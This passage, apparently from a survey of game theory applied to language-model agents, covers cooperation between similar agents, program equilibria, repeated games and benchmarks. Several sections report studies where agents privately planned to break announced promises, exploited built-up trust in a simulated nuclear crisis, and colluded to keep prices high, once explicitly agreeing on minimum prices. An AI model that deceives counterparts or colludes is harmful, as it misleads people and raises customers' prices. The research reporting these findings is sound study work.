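| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | rises from 0 to 100 percent, and is complete from a similarity of 60 to 80 percent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | rises to 70 percent at a similarity of 80 percent, then falls back to 0 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | stays at 0, even at a similarity of 100 percent |
| GPT-4o | mixes the two moves throughout, with a slow rise |

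Six of the models behaved roughly as the theory predicts, though they switched somewhat above 50 percent. This may be partly because of how they interpreted the number, since a few answers assumed that a dissimilar agent would do the opposite of whatever the model did. Under that assumption, cooperating earns 2X and defecting earns 3 − 2X, with X written as a fraction, so cooperating does at least as well only if X is at least 75 percent.

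The theory also predicts that the threshold for switching falls from 1/2 to 1/5 if each agent gets 3 more whenever the other cooperates, and Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did start cooperating much earlier with this change. But in a three-player public goods game, where the threshold is again 1/2, the models cooperated much less than in the prisoner's dilemma.

More seriously, some models respond to the word "similar" even when it means nothing. When the prompt said that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini and Claude still cooperated at high scores. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly did not, but they sometimes cooperated when the meaningless score was 100 percent. Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated when the prompt said only that a score existed but was unavailable. An agent that could fake a high score could exploit any of these models.

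Scores based on real behavior gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues compared the models' answers to sets of questions, then had the models play using the resulting scores. Scores from moral questions led to an average payoff of about 1.73, close to the 2 that full cooperation gives. On a very hard exam, the models' answers differed so much that the models nearly always defected, and their average payoff was 1.02.

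### Evidence and causes

Proponents of the causal and evidential decision theories described earlier have long disagreed about whether it is rational to cooperate with a copy. On the causal view, the agent's choice cannot affect the copy's, and defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the copy does. High similarity only means that the copy will probably defect as well, which gives no reason to cooperate.

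On the evidential view, if two agents nearly always decide alike, an agent that cooperates has strong evidence that its copy is cooperating too. It should expect a payoff close to 2 from cooperating and close to 1 from defecting.

Both kinds of reasoning appear in the models' written answers. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker and choose the dominant move. In other models, arguments that similar reasoners will reach the same conclusion became more common as the stated similarity rose, and appeared in up to 96 percent of answers. The models mostly wrote that they were maximising their own points, so concern for the other agent explains little of the cooperation. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of what models do, and accept that causal decision theorists will reject it as advice.

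The evidential argument is stronger for copies of a model than for people, because the same weights may be computing both decisions. But even for copies, it is hard to measure b, the probability that the other agent would change its move if this one did. A record of past agreement doesn't reveal it. The agents that all defected in Anthropic's game did so despite being very similar by any ordinary measure.

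The argument also seems weaker for a principal than for an agent. If a seller changes its agent's prompt to "always defect", the buyer's agent keeps its old prompt, so the two are no longer copies. The change doesn't affect the buyer's agent, so the seller gains 1, as in the ordinary game.

Kang's learning agents treat their own choices as separate from everyone else's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) drops that assumption and describes "embedded" agents, which are uncertain about their own future decisions and predict them together with everything else. These agents converge on a "subjective embedded equilibrium", which need not be a Nash equilibrium and in which an agent's own choice can be evidence about the other agents' choices. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that model-based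 agents consistently settled on cooperation when they planned optimally in simple social dilemmas. It proposes replacing Nash equilibrium with embedded equilibrium for such agents.

Embedded agents infer similarity from how the others behave, so they don't need to be given a similarity score like the meaningless ones that misled Gemini and Claude. But GPT 5.4 mini consistently defected against a supposedly identical agent, which suggests that not every current model reasons as an embedded agent would.

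### Players that read each other's code

Agents that can read each other's code don't have to guess how similar they are. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a program that can read the others' programs, and no player gains by submitting a different one. Changing one program can change what the others do, so the players don't need evidential reasoning.

The simplest cooperative example, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots get 2 each. A player who submits any other program against CliqueBot gets at most 1, because CliqueBot defects. This arrangement is fragile, because two programs that do the same thing will defect on each other if one variable has a different name.

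A sturdier program, the ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two FairBots meet, each simulation may start another, but every level has a chance ε of stopping the chain. With ε at 10 percent, a chain has nine simulations on average. The innermost program cooperates and each level outside it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Against this FairBot, a program that always defects gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating.

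The method may not work with more than two players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) points out that with three players, each simulation can start two others. At the same ε, it would start 1.8 on average, so the total could grow without end.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. No other program can exploit it, because a valid proof guarantees that the other program cooperates.

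Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can first prove that the other does. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a formal system can prove that "if P has a proof, then P is true", the theorem implies that it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If P has a proof within the maximum length, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The system can prove this, so it can also prove P.

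*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that simulation-based FairBots also cooperate with proof-based ones, so two principals don't have to agree beforehand on which kind to use.

### Checking the proofs by computer

Arguments like the one about DupocBot are easy to get wrong by hand. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version of the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines of Lean code.

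Duclaux and colleagues also determined what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, which *cooperates* unless it can prove that the other program defects. This question had been open since 2022. Their solution uses a symmetry in which swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in DupocBot produces CupodBot. The same swap turns any proof about the programs into another valid proof of the same length, so the two programs must make opposite moves. Since DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

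The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown, because a program may need to prove that another program's search failed, and nobody knows whether such a proof can be short enough to find. DupocBot's moves against two of the eight programs in the main library depend on this.

After assuming an outcome for those two cases, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a game in which each player picks one of the eight programs. The equilibria fall into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and full defection. Reading code therefore makes cooperation possible, but the players still have to select an equilibrium. When the researchers simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the two cases, about 96 percent did.

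### Programs written by language models

In 2025, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models can play this kind of game. They first checked whether models can read strategies, by asking them to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 percent when they scrambled every name in the code. Newer models should do better, but program equilibrium assumes that players never misread a program.

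Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 write programs for both players. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair submitted programs ten times, and each program played ten rounds. Before rewriting its program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one.

The programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first submission and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and drifted toward versions of tit for tat, which needs only the record of past moves. Much of the cooperation therefore seems to have come from ordinary reciprocity in repeated play, and little of it from program equilibrium. A one-round game would be a better test of program equilibrium, because a program could base its move only on the other's code.

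In a simulation of competing populations based on the prisoner's dilemma results, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive agents were each stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents that simply maximised their payoff took over.

Real agents are also harder to read than these programs. A principal can publish its agent's harness, but the decisions come from a model with billions of weights, and a company that hosts its model may let others see only the model's answers. Duclaux and colleagues analyze programs that are only partly visible. If each player can replace its program with one that looks the same to the opponent but makes any move the player likes, then players who choose their programs without randomizing can sustain only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the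 only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

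## Repeated play, promises and price collusion

Agents that expect to meet again can reward or punish each other for how they acted last time. Unlike a contract, this arrangement needs no one outside the game to enforce it.

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma used so far again and again, and after each round there is a probability d of another round. Both agents follow a rule called grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. As long as both cooperate, each expects a total of 2 + 2d + 2d² + … = 2/(1 − d). An agent that defects now gets 3 in this round and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if

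2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. When d is 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. When d is 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting about 3.3, so the agents defect.

The threat in grim trigger is credible because once one agent defects forever, the other's best response is to do the same. Tit for tat also makes defection unprofitable here when d is at least 1/2, but its threat is less credible. If Column defects once and Row retaliates, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other, and Row gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. With d at 0.9, that is worth about 15.8 to Row, while Row would get 20 by letting the defection pass and continuing to cooperate.

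### What the folk theorem leaves open

The folk theorem generalises this result. In the repeated dilemma, a player can guarantee an average of 1 per round by always defecting. If some pattern of moves gives each player an average payoff above 1, then some equilibrium produces the same pair of averages, provided d is close enough to 1.

This covers many outcomes, some of them unfair. Row could cooperate in every round while Column defects in every third one, with permanent defection as the penalty for any departure from the pattern. Row then averages 4/3 and Column 7/3, and Row still does better by keeping to the pattern than by departing from it. Permanent defection from the start is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of d. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call repeated-game theory "an existence theory, not a selection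 theory". The theory identifies the outcomes that players could sustain, but only experiments can show which of them language-model agents reach.

### Do agents take the future into account?

Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023; journal version 2025). In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 always defected after the other player had defected once, as a grim-trigger player does. Under this strategy, one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. If two grim-trigger players each defect by accident in 5 percent of rounds, their cooperation has only a 36 percent chance of lasting ten rounds.

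GPT-4 also did badly in a repeated game like Bach or Stravinsky, where it failed to follow the simple convention of taking turns. Its behavior changed when the prompt gave more information about the other player or asked it to predict the other's move before choosing.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma and directly varied how long matches were expected to last. Most tournaments began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. In each of five phases, every agent played every other, then strategies with above-average scores gained copies and the rest lost them. The prompt included the payoffs, the moves so far and the chance that the match would end after each round.

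Each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. With these payoffs, grim trigger again sustains cooperation only if d is at least 1/2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when the chance of ending is 10 or 25 percent, but not when it is 75 percent. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Model | 10% chance of ending | 25% | 75% |
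|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its play as the theory predicts and ended the 75 percent tournament with 16 of the 24 places. GPT-4o mini became more cooperative just when cooperation stopped being advantageous, and the model had been eliminated by the third phase.

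The models also wrote a short explanation of each move, almost 32,000 in all, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other models label a tenth of them. Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in about 94 percent of its explanations and the OpenAI models in 76 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that this reasoning drove the decisions, but the evidence is thin. Each tournament ran only once, and when the chance of ending was 10 percent, Gemini cooperated 87 percent of the time when it mentioned the game's length and 85 percent when it didn't. GPT-4o mini once mentioned a 75 percent chance that the game would end and cooperated anyway, because this "could foster trust".

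GPT-4's refusal to forgive was not typical. Payne and Alloui-Cros found that, in a tournament, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 percent of the time right after the other player had exploited it, compared with 47 percent for GPT-4o mini and 9 percent for Gemini.

### Paying a fair share regardless

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests newer models in a game first designed to study climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's remaining units with probability p.

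A player who pays a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 for certain if the group reaches the target. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p. The group should therefore meet the target if p is above 1/2 and pay nothing if p is below 1/2. With p at 0.1, paying nothing leaves each player with 36 on average, while paying the fair share leaves them with 20.

Huynh and colleagues ran 3,950 games with five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. When all the players were copies of one model, four of the five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive risk. Four also paid at zero risk, when contributing only lost them money. The prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording made no difference. When the prompt said that only the player's own cash mattered, most models paid less at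 zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from paying little at low risk to paying the fair share at high risk.

In separate questions, several models correctly identified which plan earned more at each risk level, but then contributed the same amount as before. They adapted no better to other players. The best response to five scripted partners who never contributed was to contribute nothing, because the group could not reach the target. The same was true with five partners who always contributed the maximum, because the group reached the target without the model's help. No model contributed nothing in either case.

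Groups like these seem to cooperate well when the risk is high, but the same groups waste almost half their money when it is low. In mixed groups, one player who stopped paying in the last round could also make everyone miss the target.

Newer models do seem to adjust better to the length of an explicit prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than its predecessor when the future was long, and recent models defect in one-round dilemmas and in the last round of finite ones. Huynh and colleagues' results show that this skill doesn't carry over to every game. (They chose models that companies might run in large numbers, and Qwen and Grok ran without extended reasoning, so stronger agents may do better.)

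### Promises that bind nobody

Agents can also say what they are going to do. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect the sender's payoff or bind the sender to any action. Whether cheap talk can carry information depends on the game. In a single prisoner's dilemma, an agent wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so it would promise to cooperate either way, and the promise carries no information. In the concert example, if she says she is going to Bach and he believes her, he goes too, and she then does best by keeping her word. Games with cheap talk also always have an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the messages.

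Agents that interact repeatedly can have a reason to keep their promises, since breaking one may make others trust them less later. *CoopEval* and similar tests measure whether agents keep cooperating, but not whether they do what they said they would.

The September 2026 study *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* measured how often agents changed their move from one round to the next. It used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to form 19,200 pairs of agents, and each pair played one of four games for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each agent sent one sentence before every move. Agents switched moves 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent with them. Messages also raised cooperation and increased average payoffs by 0.4 to 1.0 points per round, depending on the game.

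The messages mostly corrected a peculiar fault, which was that some models switched moves too often. An agent that chooses randomly between two moves, with the same odds each round, switches at most half the time on average. Without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched in every round in 91.5 percent of its games, even in a game where one move is better whatever the other player does. Messages cut switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma and 8 for Falcon. Writing and reading a sentence can therefore make some small models play more steadily, but that is different from agents making promises and believing them.

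### Planning to break one's word

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the promises agents make. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote down what it intended to do and what it would announce. The agents then made their announcements in turn, saw all of them and chose their moves. Afterwards, they rated how much they trusted one another.

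How often each model broke its word varied by game. GPT-5.2 did so 97 percent of the time in one game and 15 percent in another. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10 to 99 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 62 percent. Where agents broke their word most, their private plans described the deviation beforehand more than 90 percent of the time. However, these plans are also just text the model generated, and asking separately for an intended move and an announcement may suggest to the model that the two should differ.

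A broken promise can also be harmless. In the diner's dilemma, a group splits the bill, so each diner gains by ordering the expensive dish, although all would be better off if everyone ordered the cheap one. GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke their announcements in this game almost every time, so counting broken promises would not distinguish the two groups, but their payoffs differed. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00 each, the Nash payoff. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99.

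How often some agents broke their word changed over the rounds. In the diner's dilemma, all the Claude agents broke their word in the first round, 6 percent did in the second, and 12 to 28 percent did in each later round. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone loses unless somebody makes a sacrifice, GPT-5.2's rate rose from 10 percent to more than 30. In groups that mixed models, some models treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as cheap talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

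### Signals in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) studied announcements with much higher imaginary stakes. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. A leader could publicly signal one intention and then act differently, and the models could remember earlier surprises. Some games had a deadline.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026) describes how the models used this freedom over 21 games. In games without a deadline, Claude's actions almost always matched its signals while the stakes were low. Once the conflict had escalated, it consistently did more than it had signalled, and its opponents were slow to notice. GPT-5.2 did what it had signalled and avoided escalation, so opponents learned that they could pressure it. In games with a deadline, however, GPT-5.2 could suddenly launch a large nuclear attack.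 This fits the logic of repeated games, since a reputation for restraint loses value as the last move approaches, but other explanations are possible.

Conflict sped up when both sides found each other's signals credible. After one side used battlefield nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The available actions included eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model ever chose any of them.

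Twenty-one games is a small sample for three models, several scenarios and two kinds of time limit. The designer chose the story and the options, and a model that takes a crisis for fiction may accept risks that it otherwise wouldn't. The simulation is good evidence that models can build trust with honest signals and then exploit it, but it doesn't show how often they would do so elsewhere.

### Agents that keep prices high

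Sellers who compete on price face a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping prices high is cooperation and undercutting is defection. Cooperation between the sellers harms their customers.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents compete on price for 300 rounds, a setup economists call a Bertrand game. The two products differed slightly, so the cheaper firm won many customers but not all of them. Each agent saw the recent prices and its own sales and profits, and left notes for its next turn. Each agent's prompt set the goal of maximising long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or that the competitor was a machine. The agents could not talk to each other.

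Each unit costs 1 to make. At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn about 22.3 each. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92 and earn about 33.8 from each. If one firm charges 1.92, the demand formula implies that the other can earn about 41.2 in that round by cutting its price to 1.66. With a permanent return to 1.47 as the punishment, the monopoly price is an equilibrium if d is at least

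(41.2 − 33.8) / (41.2 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39.

The agents quickly reached prices above the Nash level. A small change in the prompt had a large effect. Agents told not to do anything that would hurt profits earned close to the monopoly profit and set higher prices than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2.

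Other experiments show how much collusion depends on market conditions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1. Two patient agents priced 22 percent above the competitive level. That margin fell to 10 percent when one of the two cared only about the short term, and to 7 percent when one had less market data. Three patient agents raised prices by 36 percent, four by 11 percent and five by 3 percent.

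Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand game with the same wholesale cost of 10. Given a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny, though Anthropic doesn't say how many runs this happened in. A channel would help a large group settle on a price. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, also saw sellers drift into high prices without a channel, and found that warnings in the prompt often failed to prevent it.

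The software around the model also affects pricing. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that read the raw price history and set one price every round could keep prices high. Agents that instead read a summary and set probabilities for a range of prices every 25 rounds moved toward the competitive price when they played one another.

### Punishment or merely similar behavior?

High prices alone don't show that any agent would punish a price cut. An agent might price high because it misjudges demand or favors round numbers, and copies of one model would all make the same mistake, much as Anthropic's copies all defected at once.

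Fish and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence for punishment. First, they rewound games, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars and erased its other notes. The agent's prices rose by 0.039 on average, so such a sentence can raise prices slightly. Second, they found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, with a coefficient of 0.10 under the prompt that led to higher prices and 0.02 under the other.

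That second pattern can arise without collusion, because in this market a firm that maximises only its current profit should also cut its price somewhat when its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, told gpt-oss-20b to care only about the current round, which removes any reason to punish, and still got a coefficient of 0.21.

In their own test, Tran and Yu copy a running market and force one agent to cut its price for one round. The copy uses the same random seeds as the original, so apart from some computational noise, any difference in what the rival does next comes from the cut. Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and one is forced down to 1.63. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next round of the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the cut in full. A firm that only maximises current profit would match roughly 30 to 40% of the cut. The rival is enforcing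 a high price if it matches clearly more than that and the cut ends up losing money.

Tran and Yu trained two agents from the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B. One learned against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting unless a price war deterred it. Tran and Yu then paired each agent with a copy of itself. The last column is in units of one round's Nash profit.

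| Training rival | Profit, relative to Nash | Share of a 10% cut that the copy follows | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the agent's last price | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Undercuts unless deterred | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charge twice their cost and earn almost the same. In the first pair, either agent could undercut the other without being punished, but neither does, because in training they learned to avoid a punishment that their copies never carry out. Only the second pair enforces its price, but even there, price cuts of up to 5 percent are profitable, and the result held in only four of nine training runs.

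Tran and Yu tested nine agents that were prompted but not trained, and only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. It matched a 10 percent cut almost exactly, whereas a firm maximising current profit would have cut its price by only 0.37 times as much. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't clearly above the Nash level. Open models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16 percent of their responses but never retaliated. High prices therefore look like habit for most of the prompted agents, while GPT-5.2 has at least one of the reactions that a cartel needs.

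An agent that reacts to a single forced price cut may not be deliberately punishing it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), which examines simpler learning algorithms, cites a finding by Epivent and Lambin that price wars followed price rises as well as cuts. A rule that reacts to any disturbance, or copies the last price it saw, isn't aimed at cheating. It may still deter cheating, which is why Tran and Yu count it as enforcement. To tell deliberate punishment from a reflex, a tester would have to force rises as well as cuts, vary their size and length, and check whether the agent still punishes when doing so costs it money. Proving that a pair of strategies is an equilibrium would mean trying every deviation, which is feasible with two prices but not with fifteen.

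Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should measure the price, because customers pay too much whatever the agents' reasoning. That is fair about the harm, but the remedy depends on the cause. Hiding rivals' prices makes it harder for agents to detect and punish a price cut, but it would not affect an agent that charges twice its cost because two is a round number.

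## Measuring agents with games

Tran and Yu's two pairs of pricing agents earned almost the same profit, although only one pair punished price cuts. A single score can easily hide a difference like that, so it matters what the score is supposed to measure. People who test agents with games usually want to know who wins against a particular field of opponents, how much a perfect opponent could gain, or how good each decision was. Each of these needs its own measure:

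- A **head-to-head rating** gives every agent a number, fitted so that the difference between two agents' numbers predicts the result when they meet.
- **NashConv** adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. It is zero at a Nash equilibrium.
- The **regret** of a decision is how much more the best available move would have earned, on average, than the move the agent made.

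### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Row and Column each show heads or tails. Row wins 1 from Column if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose Row shows heads 60 percent of the time and Column 50 percent. The coins match half the time, so both players average 0.

Row can't do better, because every strategy averages 0 against a fair coin. Column can raise its average to 0.2 by always showing tails, which wins 60 percent of the time and loses 40 percent. NashConv is therefore 0 + 0.2 = 0.2. The table compares three strategies for Row against the same fair coin.

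| Row shows heads | Row's average result | Regret of Row's choices | NashConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| always | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A player who always shows heads looks flawless by two of the three measures, right up to the moment it meets somebody who has noticed. (The weakness does appear in Column's regret. When Row shows heads 60 percent of the time, heads earns Column 0.4 less than tails, and Column shows heads half the time.)

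A NashConv of zero doesn't guarantee large winnings. No opponent can exploit a player who picks rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but that player only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock.

NashConv is also much harder to compute than a rating, which only needs match results. The tester has to know the agent's action probabilities at every information set and then find a best response over the whole game tree. Even at one information set, it takes about 100 samples to tell a 60 percent probability from a 50 percent one with any confidence.

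### Who else entered

Suppose three agents enter a tournament. R always beats S, S always beats P, and P always beats R, so each wins one of its two matches. If somebody then enters two more copies of S under other names, R beats three of its four opponents and P loses to three of its four. R's win rate rises from 50 to 75 percent and P's falls from 50 to 25 percent, though neither agent has changed.

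Real competitions are vulnerable to this problem. In *MINDGAMES*, teams entered about 12 agents each on average. Fitting a rating to the results doesn't remove the problem, because one number per agent can't represent a cycle.

Equilibrium-based ratings treat the choice of agent as a game. Two players each pick an entrant, and each player's payoff is the average result of their entrant against the other's. In the equilibrium of this "meta-game", each player picks R, P and S with probability one third each, and can divide the third for S among its copies in any way. An entrant's rating is its expected payoff against this mixture, which here is 0 for every entrant, with or without the copies. An entrant that loses to everybody gets no weight in the mixture, so beating it doesn't raise anyone's rating.

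In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues analyse language models that bargain over how to divide a set of items. They treat each model as a "meta-strategy" that turns a description of the bargaining problem into a way of negotiating, then estimate the meta-game from play and look for its equilibria.

A meta-game may have several equilibria, which could give an entrant several ratings. Deviation ratings avoid this and work for more than two players. They use a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of strategies in which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. A strategy's rating is the gain from committing to it, which is zero or less at such an equilibrium. The method picks the equilibrium that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible,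 then the next largest, and so on. This gives each strategy a single rating, and adding copies of a strategy still doesn't change the ratings.

Replicator dynamics instead model how a population changes over time. An agent's share grows at a rate proportional to both its current size and the amount by which the agent's payoff exceeds the population average. With one R, one P and three copies of S, and with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, R earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, P earns −0.4 and S earns 0. R would rank first in a table of win rates. Under replicator dynamics, R spreads at first, but this helps P, which then helps S, and the shares circle around one third without settling. Payne and Alloui-Cros applied a similar principle in tournaments where they gave successful strategies more copies.

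Ordinary win rates are still useful. A firm whose customers nearly all use S should send R, and it can learn this by measuring win rates against the agents its customers actually use.

### Fresh games from a generator

GTBench (2024) tests models on ten fixed games and scores them mainly on whether they win. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed suites have three problems. Models may eventually reach the top of the scale. Well-known games are often in the training data, so a model may remember how to play them. And results on a fixed list of games don't show how performance changes when the game changes.

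Their alternative is a program that generates new two-player, zero-sum betting games, for which no strategy guides exist. One of these games uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king in two suits. Each player gets three cards and ten chips. Between betting rounds, a player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50 percent chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king.

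The generator tried 12,351 random seeds and kept 2,000 games that passed its checks. It rejected a game if, for instance, one seat won more than 65 percent of decided deals under random play. Shadarevian and colleagues then picked 50 games that differed as much as possible and described each on five axes:

- **State space:** how many distinct situations a player can face.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the comparison between the moves available now depends on what happens later in the deal.
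- **Opponent dependence:** how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- **Private information:** how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
- **Precision:** how much a near miss costs, such as betting one step too high.

They measured all five by simulating simple players, so no language model's results affected the scores.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches of a single deal each. Opponents played each deal from both seats, so neither could benefit from a better seat. The models didn't know whom they were playing and remembered nothing from earlier deals. Ratings are in chips per game.

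| Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | 0.55 to 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | 0.42 to 0.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | 0.56 to 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | 0.34 to 0.56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | 0.08 to 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 |
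| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 |

The difference between two models' ratings predicts how far one will finish ahead of the other. GPT-6 Astra should finish each deal about 3.3 chips ahead of Llama, by winning about 1.6 chips from it. The order at the top is uncertain, especially for GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1, which joined in September and played only three to five opponents each.

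When Shadarevian and colleagues ranked the models by wins instead of chips, the order changed somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order). The prompt told the models to maximise chips, and a player doing that may rightly accept many small losses for a few large wins.

The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips over all 50 games and 5.6 chips on the eight hardest. Part of that increase comes from higher stakes. Adjusting for stakes reduces the gap on the hard games from 1.7 to 1.35 times the overall gap. Temporal contingency separated the models most clearly.

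### Playing against the equilibrium

Shadarevian and colleagues also solved 27 of the games and had ten models play against the equilibrium strategy. A player can at best break even against it on average. The five frontier models did so, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest lost 0.88.

They then scored 66,306 individual decisions. The frontier models had zero regret in 98 percent of their decisions on the easiest third of the games and 93 percent on the hardest third. For the weakest models, the share fell from 89 to 69 percent. GPT-6 Astra had zero regret in 99.1 percent of its decisions overall and more than 98 percent in every third. But only two of the 16 games in the hardest third were small enough to score, so there is the least evidence for the third in which the models differ most.

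A player can have zero regret against an equilibrium opponent and still be exploitable, as matching pennies shows. The models mostly didn't randomise as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated that an opponent who exploited this predictability would gain surprisingly little, about 0.06 chips per deal from the best models and 0.13 from the weakest.

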